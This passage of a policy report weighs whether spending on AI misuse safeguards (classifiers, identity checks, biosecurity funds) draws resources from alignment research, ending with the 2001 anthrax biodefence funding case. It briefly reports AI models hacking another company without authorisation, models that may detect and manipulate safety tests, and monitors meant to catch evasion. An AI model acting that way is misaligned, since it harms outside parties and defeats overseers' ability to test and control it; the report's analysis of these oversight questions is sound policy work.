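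A model that resists universal jailbreaks can still help an attacker, who may need answers to only a few questions. Outside testers found a general way around Anthropic's 2025 biology filters in about 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it. Somebody prepared to work for months on a weapon could put in that much time. But finding a jailbreak takes many failed attempts, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the account and close it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists other weaknesses. Attackers can spread a dangerous question over several accounts, a classifier can misinterpret its constitution, and screening delays the model's answers.

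This work continues after a model is released, with no natural end. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones and warns that attackers will continually adapt. The people who maintain the classifiers therefore can't all move to other projects.

### Letting vetted users past the filters

Attackers are so rare that almost everyone a classifier blocks is harmless. Many are biologists or network defenders, whose questions look like an attacker's. To avoid blocking them, companies check who these users are and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

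Cybersecurity has the more developed programmes, including OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The company keeps adding products in this field. It announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, according to its *Safety* news page.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes exemptions from its biology classifiers for trusted users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a special-access programme for the life sciences, which gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. A vaccine researcher may need to know exactly what makes a virus more transmissible, and a filter can't distinguish that researcher from a terrorist by the wording of the question. Knowing the user's employer and verified identity helps somewhat.

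The Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks as experimental when it surveyed defences against biological misuse. Criminals can pass the checks with stolen identities, and the checks raise privacy concerns and shut out people with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. They also create different work from classifiers, because staff have to check documents, decide hard cases and watch approved accounts for abuse. Few of those staff are likely to be alignment researchers. Identity-check programmes also bring in paying customers, so a company has a commercial reason to expand them even without an attack.

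### What triggers work on misalignment

The current frameworks also have thresholds for misalignment. The table sets them beside the nearest thresholds for biological weapons.

| | Biological weapons | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trigger: significant help to people with basic technical training. Response: classifiers, vetted access, continual jailbreak testing and security controls | Trigger: people rely heavily on AI systems that have sensitive access and enough autonomy and subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Response: regular public reports on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring |
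| OpenAI | Trigger: meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat. Response: no release unless the remaining risk is acceptable | Trigger: the model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Response: the same rule on release, but most of these tiers are "exploratory" |
| Google | Trigger: enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale. Response: safeguards, a safety case and protection of the weights | Trigger: Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Response: periodic risk assessments, and further safeguards if they find too much risk |

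Anthropic's entries differ most. For biology, the company commits to keeping particular defences running, and an outsider could test whether they work. For misalignment, it commits mainly to describing the situation, although it expects to be able to argue strongly that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. It says it doesn't guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This is less of a problem for jailbreak tests, because the classifier doesn't change its behaviour to pass them.

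Anthropic has more specific plans for a later threshold, when its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or when automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. It would then carry out systematic alignment assessments that use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It would also log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for dangerous behaviour by people or models.

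Google treats the misalignment trigger in the table as a lower-level warning and does not require a safety case for it. It does require one when models substantially speed up or automate AI research.

Stein-Perlman had noticed the imbalance between misuse and misalignment in April 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomed OpenAI's decision to cover misaligned models used inside the company. The previous version had dealt with alignment in a single sentence. But OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misalignment looked inadequate to Stein-Perlman, and the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that they worked.

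By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman compared their plans and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their defences against misuse, with decent evidence that the defences were robust, while Google DeepMind and xAI had revealed very little about theirs. Stein-Perlman found Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for misalignment weaker. Anthropic had promised little more than to write a case for safety once its models could do the work of a junior researcher, and OpenAI was ambiguous about what would trigger its plan. Google DeepMind's misalignment plan was good in the abstract but lacked the detail to be credible, and xAI proposed mainly to measure how often its model lied. Stein-Perlman considered misalignment a much harder and more important problem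 than misuse.

The 2026 documents only partly support that assessment. Anthropic's old policy, as the company described it in February 2026, required it to make a case that its models were safe against misalignment once they crossed a threshold in AI research ability. The new policy requires reports every three to six months, which will provide more information, but Anthropic has dropped its commitment to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors do. Google's framework still gives little detail about what Google would do with a misaligned model.

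OpenAI has changed the most, largely through measures it adopted after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused some training and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout the training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue, though the company described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model had to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside the research environment. Tests at that stage check whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it doesn't. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety, Saachi Jain,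 said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI therefore now has a working gate for alignment as well as for misuse. In at least one case, a single threshold has led to both kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, after GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether caused by misuse or misalignment.

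### Why release gates attract engineers

Suppose a company plans to release a model in June. In May, testers find a jailbreak that gets past the model's biology classifier, and under its framework the company can't release the model until it fixes the classifier. Another team is studying whether models hide their aims, but no release depends on the result. If ten engineers become available, they will almost certainly go to the classifier, even if nobody believes that misuse is the greater danger, because every week of delay costs the company sales and the testers can tell it when the problem is solved.

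Anthropic's experience fits this account. After two and a half years, Anthropic concluded that its policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, citing its work to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard as an example. This is weak evidence because the company was judging its own policy, and it doesn't show where the engineers came from. But the early classifier work shows that a requirement can attract effort even before it takes effect.

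Anthropic has tried to create similar pressure for alignment. Its 2026 policy requires it to publish its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which includes goals for alignment, and to grade its own progress. Anthropic says it does this because such work can conflict with immediate commercial aims, which otherwise makes it hard to prioritise. But the goals are not binding. Missing one would embarrass Anthropic but would not keep a product off the market the way an unmet release condition would.

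A disaster blamed on misuse could make companies' existing safety requirements stricter without a new policy. When Google's staff judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they may consider how frequent and severe related events have been. A worse record means the safeguards have to be stronger. They may also consider whether a rival's model is already available with weaker protections, since Google's own release would then add less risk. That argument would be much harder to make in public after an attack. OpenAI reviews its governance framework at least once a year and considers, among other things, incidents elsewhere in the industry.

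Anthropic has described a possible higher standard. It recommends that the whole industry make jailbreaks unreliable, even for well-funded teams, on models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons. After an attack, a company could adopt that standard early or extend its filters to more subjects. Either way, the staff who run its classifiers would need help quickly.

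The same mechanism could benefit alignment research. Google's staff may also consider past incidents when they assess misalignment, and OpenAI's new requirements followed an attack by its own models. After a disaster, companies would tighten whichever check people thought had failed, so the effect on research depends heavily on whom people blame.

Companies can also respond to a demanding safety requirement by avoiding it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that costly mandatory safeguards gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic may also have made a requirement easier to meet when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. Public scrutiny after an attack would make both tactics riskier, which would make the engineering needed to meet the requirements more attractive.

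### Would alignment researchers have to do the work?

If companies hired separate people for misuse and alignment, stricter misuse requirements would not take staff from alignment teams. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI set up its alignment and Preparedness teams separately in 2023, and in 2026 it had separate leaders for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Few alignment researchers have the skills to vet users or to judge whether an answer would really help someone grow a pathogen. In April 2026, Anthropic drew most of its extra security staff from product engineers.

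The people who develop classifiers overlap more with alignment researchers. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of Anthropic's newest classifier paper, was also the lead author of a well-known 2023 paper on interpretability, a field in which many alignment researchers work. That background suits the work, because the new classifier's low-compute detector reads the model's internal activity. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team before leading alignment research at Anthropic, is listed as an author on the original 2025 paper, though a senior researcher may appear on a long author list after giving only advice. These examples show that some of the same people can do both jobs, but they don't prove that alignment research lost anything. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues wrote a single plan for misuse and misalignment.

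Separate teams can also compete for the same resources. OpenAI's leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, who would have to weigh their competing requests after an attack. The company monitors its own models first with detectors that read their internal activity, so the engineers who build those detectors would be obvious candidates to improve a misuse filter. Product engineers could take over much of the routine work, but they would need time to learn to train such a detector, and a company trying to get its model back on the market might not want to wait.

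## What governments and funders pay for and require

Governments and charitable funders could ease this competition for staff or make it worse. A government can order companies to do safety work and can also pay people outside them to do it, while a foundation can only pay. After an AI misuse disaster, voters and donors would want quick action, and the quickest option is usually to expand something that already exists.

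### What governments already know how to do

A government can make a biological attack harder without knowing how AI models work internally. Police can watch suspects, customs officers can stop equipment at the border, and health agencies can stockpile drugs. An attacker who wants to build a pathogen from a digital sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA, so a government can also require sellers to check their customers and what they order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 experts, who thought that the most practical measures currently lay outside the model, such as at DNA suppliers. The White House published a framework for screening DNA orders in 2024, and the National Institutes of Health attached related conditions to its grants.

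There is no such checkpoint for misalignment. The nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, but restricting chips slows the development of every large model, whatever its aims. To find out whether a particular model has unintended aims, officials need access to the model, people able to study it, and methods that work. Current methods are still poor. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

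Officials may also lack access to new models. The British institute tests models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to demand them and depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. A government without access could not test whether a model helps with weapons. It could still screen DNA orders and repair its own computer networks, but it could do much less on alignment.

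Existing programmes against biological threats are also very large. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) counts fifteen US federal agencies with a part in the national biodefence strategy and puts federal spending on pandemic preparedness in 2024 at about $20 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal body that tests advanced AI models for biological risks. Nabi cites a recommendation that Congress give CAISI and related AI safety work at least $8 million to $10 million a year, about one two-thousandth of the spending on pandemic preparedness.

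A large budget doesn't guarantee that the money goes to the right threat. Nabi's main complaint is that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defences against engineered weapons. For example, only researchers with federal funding have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, so commercial customers can use suppliers that don't. This resembles the worry that AI misuse, a more familiar danger, would take money from alignment. But Nabi infers the crowding out by comparing budgets, and doesn't trace any money moving between them.

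Most government spending on defenses against AI misuse would go to vaccines, disease monitoring, DNA screening and network security rather than to filters or access rules for AI models. Virologists and network engineers would do most of that work, so it would take few people from alignment research.

### Britain's change of name and what followed

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute's original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on risks such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyber attacks,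 and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

All of those examples are misuse, so the new name looked like the shift that alignment researchers fear, and it happened without a disaster. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, denied that the institute's work would change. Ten days later, he added in a statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks.

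The institute's spending over the next year supports what Kyle said. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offered researchers up to £200,000 per project. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that the UK government advertised the fund as a way to protect critical systems from failure and prevent misuse, and that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also mentioned human oversight of autonomous systems. In July 2025 the institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project, which funds only alignment research, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time.

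By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* credits £5.6 million of this to OpenAI, and lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charitable funds, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute among the other supporters. The institute became a significant funder of alignment research, partly by collecting money from others, even though it had just announced a focus on misuse and its new name suggested a move away from alignment.

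The UK government had promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later posted a notice on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute did not give a reason in the notice.

In October 2026 the government announced a much larger package. The first two rows below show the institute's earlier grant programmes. The amounts in the other rows come from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

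| Announced | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | £5 million | Challenge Fund: misuse, failures of critical systems, human oversight |
| July 2025, enlarged by February 2026 | £27 million, including private money | Alignment Project |
| October 2026 | £165 million | Biosecurity: £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, £65 million for tracking pathogens and developing treatments and vaccines |
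| October 2026 | £130 million | Cyber defence: a centre for finding vulnerabilities and a "National Cyber Shield" |
| October 2026 | £120 million | AI Security Institute: testing AI systems, research and technical standards |

The biosecurity and cyber lines add up to £295 million, about eleven times the Alignment Project's funding. The ratio is rough because the sums cover different periods and some of the pathogen money would also help against a natural outbreak. The institute's £120 million matters more for alignment. It could pay for several more rounds of alignment grants or for none, because the government has not said how it will split the money between alignment and testing models for dangerous abilities.

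The biosecurity line is large partly because Britain already had biosecurity plans to fund. It had published a biological security strategy in 2023 and pledged investment in a network of national biosecurity centres, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. Companies also found the new lab easy to support. OpenAI promised it £100 million in computing, model credits and access to models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Including those promises, the lab has up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The face value of OpenAI's contribution is about eighteen times that of its gift to the Alignment Project, but credits for a company's own models cost it less than cash.

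A month later, in late November, an attack apparently carried out with AI tools hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The practical measures that followed all concerned computer security. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for other departments and a rapid check of the whole government's cyber defences. He also promised a review of whether new security rules should apply to government services.

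Burnham's public appeal on AI that same day was instead mainly about keeping AI under human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports Burnham's warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. It also reports a promise to put human control at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The first of Burnham's four proposed safeguards is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. Burnham attributed the concern to conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies.

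A government still talked about misalignment after an attack blamed on people using AI, and the attack may even have given the subject a larger audience. But the attack was far smaller than the imagined disaster, and a government can talk about misalignment without funding work on it. The same announcement mentioned £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That money was not a response to the attack, since the Budget was due about a month earlier. None of it was earmarked for alignment research, although some of the testing might contribute to it.

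### The United States

The US also renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Misalignment is harder to demonstrate in advance, so this wording favours misuse, though it doesn't exclude anything. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested two ways hostile people could exploit the models, measuring how often the models obeyed malicious requests after a common jailbreak and how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent built on them.

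Nabi reports that CAISI faced a proposed budget cut of 35% for the 2026 fiscal year, despite having a suitable remit. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI's parent agency to test advanced models for dangerous biological abilities, but provided no money, test procedures or means of enforcement. The plan also recommended a programme on AI interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The federal government thus endorsed work on both misuse and alignment, but was slow to fund even the misuse work, which it understood better.

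Federal action sped up in 2026. The table compares five steps with what had happened shortly before. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the first two, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports the subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord.

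| Step in 2026 | What came before | Risk addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June: an executive order sets up voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release | The order predates the summer's attacks by AI models on outside companies | Either, depending on what officials test for |
| 12 June: the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, until 1 July | Also predates those attacks | Mainly misuse, since export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries |
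| July: members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | Loss of control |
| Summer: the FTC begins an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirms in October | The inquiry began in the season of the attacks, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents | Harm to consumers, from either cause |
| 29 September: companies sign the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments | Anthropic had disclosed the last of its four cases on 9 September | Either |

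The Kill Switch Act most clearly fits the idea that lawmakers choose a remedy based on what they think went wrong. AI systems had broken into another company's computers without anyone asking them to, and the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Lieu, one of its supporters, argued for it by citing unauthorised hacks that models were already carrying out. But an off switch contains a misaligned system without improving its aims. A company could comply fully without hiring any more alignment researchers, and could also use the switch to cut off criminals.

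The accord is more open-ended. Six companies agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If an AI-assisted attack happened before then, officials could easily write standards that focus on jailbreaks and customer checks. After another case like Hugging Face, they would have more reason to ask about the models' own behaviour.

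The June steps are the most informative for the claim about alignment research because they show what the government does when it wants to act fast. The Commerce Department took two models off the market using a power designed for foreign trade. No comparable power lets a department order a company to find out why a model deceives its supervisors.

### Whether the laws cover loss of control

State legislatures and the European Union have written more detailed rules than Congress. The four that matter most for the largest AI companies are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. If these rules dealt only with misuse, companies would have a legal reason to favour work on misuse over alignment research.

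California's SB 53 and the EU code both cover loss of control as well as misuse. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An incident qualifies if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The EU code names four risks that companies must always assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to fit both the Californian law and the EU code, and the framework covers the same four risks.

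New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Its definition of serious harm also included crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that went further on enforcement. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

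Laws that cover misuse and alignment equally may still lead companies to do more work on misuse. These laws mostly require companies to publish a plan, follow it and report serious incidents. An auditor can hire people to attack a company's misuse filters, but has no equally reliable check on alignment, since a model may recognise the tests. A company with a thin alignment section in its plan could therefore comply more easily than one with a weak filter against biological misuse. None of these laws sets a minimum for spending on alignment research.

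Governments also find it easier to add rules about misuse. By September 2026, California's legislature had passed AB 1864, which would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards. The bill does not regulate what happens inside AI companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed it on behalf of OpenAI, along with bills on independent assessment and AI auditors' qualifications.

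Lehane's proposals for misalignment had not got as far. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and prove that their safeguards work, and it was still developing its own scheme for reporting such incidents. OpenAI had an interest in rules that its monitors already met, and its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Even so, the proposal shows that lawmakers could create a duty for misalignment that resembles a release gate. Monitoring would only find bad behaviour, and correcting it would still require research.

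### What state AI committees worry about

The laws in California, New York and Illinois may give too favourable a picture of American state politics. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined what state officials discuss before they legislate. It found committees set up by governors or legislatures to study AI in 31 states, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. It then compared the risks in these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research papers.

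None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, while 48% of the research papers did. The committees also paid little attention to catastrophic misuse. Only 16% of the reports mentioned cyber attacks, weapons or mass harm, against 57% of the papers. (The paper's main text gives 13%, but 16% fits three reports out of 18.) Three reports against none is weak evidence that governments overlook misalignment more than misuse. If the two subjects were equally likely to come up, all three mentions would be of the same subject about a quarter of the time.

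The committees wrote much more about everyday problems. They discussed AI that works worse for some groups of people than for others in half of their reports, and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their results in half. Fraud, scams and manipulation appeared in 44%, a slightly higher share than in the literature. This is evidence that officials readily recognise misuse when it looks like ordinary crime, but weaker evidence of how they would compare a bioweapon with a misaligned system.

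The comparison is also slanted, since the catalogue's documents were chosen because they classify AI risks, while many committees mainly wanted to promote economic growth or improve public services. Reports by such committees would mention fewer risks of every kind. Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention, however brief, so a zero means that the subject was missing from the report. They didn't interview the members, who may still have thought about it.

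The biggest limitation is the reports' age. The oldest, Vermont's, dates from 2020 and the newest from 2025, so none of the committees knew about the attacks that AI models carried out in the summer of 2026. The study covers every such report that the search found, so it is a good record of what those 18 committees published, but it can't show what the other states thought or what any state would write today. Still, if a misuse disaster had struck in 2025, these reports would have given little support to anyone arguing that misaligned systems deserved equal attention.

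### Grants, and whether the money was new

Charitable funders matter to alignment research because they support people outside the big companies. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It has a separate programme for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The total of that programme's grants would not measure spending on AI misuse, because better masks or cleaner indoor air protect people from pandemics however they start.

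The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is potentially much richer. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it called AI resilience. It set no deadline for spending the money, and "resilience" could include alignment research, biosecurity and cyber defence.

No reliable total for 2025 and 2026 separates grants for alignment from grants for AI-related biosecurity and cyber defence. The Alignment Project's £27 million is the clearest figure for alignment, but adding it to other funders' figures could count some money twice, because several charitable funds and companies paid into the project. Coefficient Giving's $40 million can't simply be added either, because it was a plan rather than a record of payments.

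Even a good total would not show whether money for misuse work had come out of alignment research. That would take evidence of an alignment budget falling when a misuse budget rose, and a document or decision connecting the two. Britain comes closest to meeting the first condition. The second round of alignment grants did not go ahead as promised, and in the same year the government allocated £295 million to biosecurity and cyber defence. Nothing published connects those decisions. The first round's 60 projects kept their grants, the October package gave the institute itself £120 million, and the institute, with about 100 technical staff, may have been too busy to run another round. On this evidence, alignment research's share of British funding fell, and whether it also lost money depends on how the institute spends its new allocation.

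A foundation might be more likely than a government to move money away from existing work after an attack. A government can borrow or raise taxes to fund new programmes without cutting old ones. A foundation usually plans its giving in advance, so a large emergency grant for biosecurity would have to come out of other grants unless its donors give more. Where separate teams hold the budgets for AI and biosecurity, as at Coefficient Giving, the first cuts might fall on other biosecurity projects. The leadership would then have to decide whether to keep the same split between the two budgets, and an attack that killed thousands of people would be a strong argument for changing it.

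## US biodefence research after the 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters posted in the autumn of 2001 resembled an AI misuse disaster on a small scale, though they didn't involve AI. They caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal (Morse 2015, in *Pathogen Security*). Within two years, a single agency's annual spending on research into defences against biological weapons had risen from about $40 million to more than $1 billion, and scientists in neighbouring fields were complaining that they were paying for the increase.

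The case is useful because a public body distributed the money and published its accounts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US public funder of medical research, and its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) pays for most of its work on infections. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. NIAID's research made up a little over a fifth of the 2005 total.

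The anthrax letters came weeks after the September 11 attacks, and NIAID gives both as the reason for the biodefence funding. Nobody can say how much funding the five anthrax deaths would have led to without the September 11 attacks.

### Where the money went

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). They follow the US fiscal year, which ends in September, so the 2001 budget predates the response to the letters.

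| Fiscal year | Biodefence | Other research | Total | Biodefence share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 1,777 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2,041 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 2,340 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 3,607 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 4,142 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 4,304 | 39% |

Other research received more money even though its share of the total fell. Between 2000 and 2005, the total grew 2.42-fold, while the share going to other research fell from 98.1% to 61.5%. Using the break-even formula from the start of this report, g × s′/s, we get 2.42 × 61.5/98.1, or 1.52, so other research finished with 52% more money than it started with. It would have broken even if the total had grown only 1.6-fold, to about $2.84 billion.

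The 52% gain is before inflation. Assuming research costs rose by 4% a year, the real gain was about 25%.

It is harder to tell how much money other research would have received if nobody had posted the letters. Congress was in the middle of doubling the NIH's budget, so NIAID would have grown anyway. The rest of the NIH provides a rough comparison, because biodefence was mostly NIAID's job. From 2001 to 2005, funding for NIAID's other research grew by 32%, and the NIH's non-biodefence budget as a whole grew by 31%. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other research, we would expect that research to have grown more slowly than the NIH's overall non-biodefence budget, but it grew at about the same rate.

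This check would miss an effect on the whole NIH budget, since Congress might have given every institute a bit more if it had not been paying for biodefence. NIAID argues that the money was never available for anything else, because the administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence research and the alternatives to the NIH were the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. That is plausible, but it comes from the agency that received the money.

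### The open letter

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published a letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, signed by 758 microbiologists, as Miller reported in *Scientists*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had helped to organise the letter, said that spending on biodefence was leaving critical basic research undone, and that the next breakthroughs in microbiology were now less likely to come from Americans.

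The evidence in Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* was a table counting the grants NIAID awarded before and after the start of fiscal 2001. It includes grants to study model organisms, which are microbes used to learn how cells work in general.

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15-fold increase |
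| Other model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | −41% |
| Other disease-causing microorganisms | 627 | 457 | −27% |

NIAID replied within two weeks and rejected the whole analysis. It first objected that the signatories had looked at only four of the panels that review grant applications. Twenty-one panels reviewed applications on bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did by 2004. If applications had moved to other panels, the signatories' count would fall even though the research continued.

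This is a serious objection, but NIAID's evidence for it is incomplete. NIAID published a graph showing that the total number of bacterial physiology grants from all the panels rose sharply once the biodefence money arrived in 2003. The total doesn't separate biodefence grants from the rest, so new grants on the physiology of the anthrax bacterium could have produced the rise while grants on harmless bacteria fell.

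NIAID also pointed out that the signatories had compared five full years with four and a third. Extending the second period to five years at the same rate reduces the 41% fall to 32% and the 27% fall to 16%, so the unequal periods explain only part of each decline.

Another complaint was about how the signatories counted grants. They had searched a public database of grant summaries for the names of microbes, and NIAID noted that the word "plague" appears in more summaries than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. A search like this can overstate the rise in bioweapons research. Once money was available for anthrax, scientists had a reason to mention it in their summaries, so a grant could move to a different row of the table even if the experiments stayed the same.

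In terms of the formula, the critics and the agency disagreed only about g, the growth in the total, because their figures show almost the same loss of share. If no grant appears in two rows, the signatories' total rose 8%, from 1,150 grants to 1,243, while the share going to subjects other than bioweapons agents fell from 97% to 60%. In NIAID's budget, that share fell from 98% to 61%, but the total more than doubled. Other subjects therefore lost a third of their grants by the signatories' count, while their funding in NIAID's budget rose by half.

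Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. NIAID's budget covers HIV, malaria, allergies and much else, while the signatories cared mainly about basic research on bacteria. In its reply, NIAID listed fields that had grown between 2000 and 2004: tuberculosis by 105%, hepatitis B and C by 88%, staphylococci and enterococci by 63%, and malaria by 40%. Every field listed concerns a disease or a microbe that causes one, and NIAID gave no figure for work on model organisms, where the signatories had found the steepest fall.

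So NIAID was probably right that infectious-disease research as a whole gained, but it did not refute the claim that basic bacteriology lost. But biodefence may not have caused that loss. That same month, 77 scientists in the NIH's own laboratories also wrote to Zerhouni that the agency was neglecting basic science. Their letter avoided blaming biodefence, according to Miller in *NIH scientists criticize agency*. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters.

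### Old work under a new heading

Part of the apparent shift came from relabelling. Before 2003, NIAID paid for much of its research on anthrax, plague and similar microbes from general microbiology funds. It then moved these studies to the biodefence budget and spent the freed money on grants for research on other microbes. If the "other research" column for 2000 still includes such studies, research unrelated to biodefence grew by somewhat more than 52%.

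NIAID also defined biodefence broadly. Its list of more than 50 organisms included influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, Salmonella and the SARS coronavirus. Between 2000 and 2004, its spending on Salmonella research outside its own laboratories rose by 270%, on Shigella by 560% and on Campylobacter by 617%. All three cause ordinary food poisoning or dysentery, and NIAID attributed much of the increase to biodefence money. The signatories had themselves listed salmonellosis, shigellosis and tuberculosis among the diseases that mattered most for public health.

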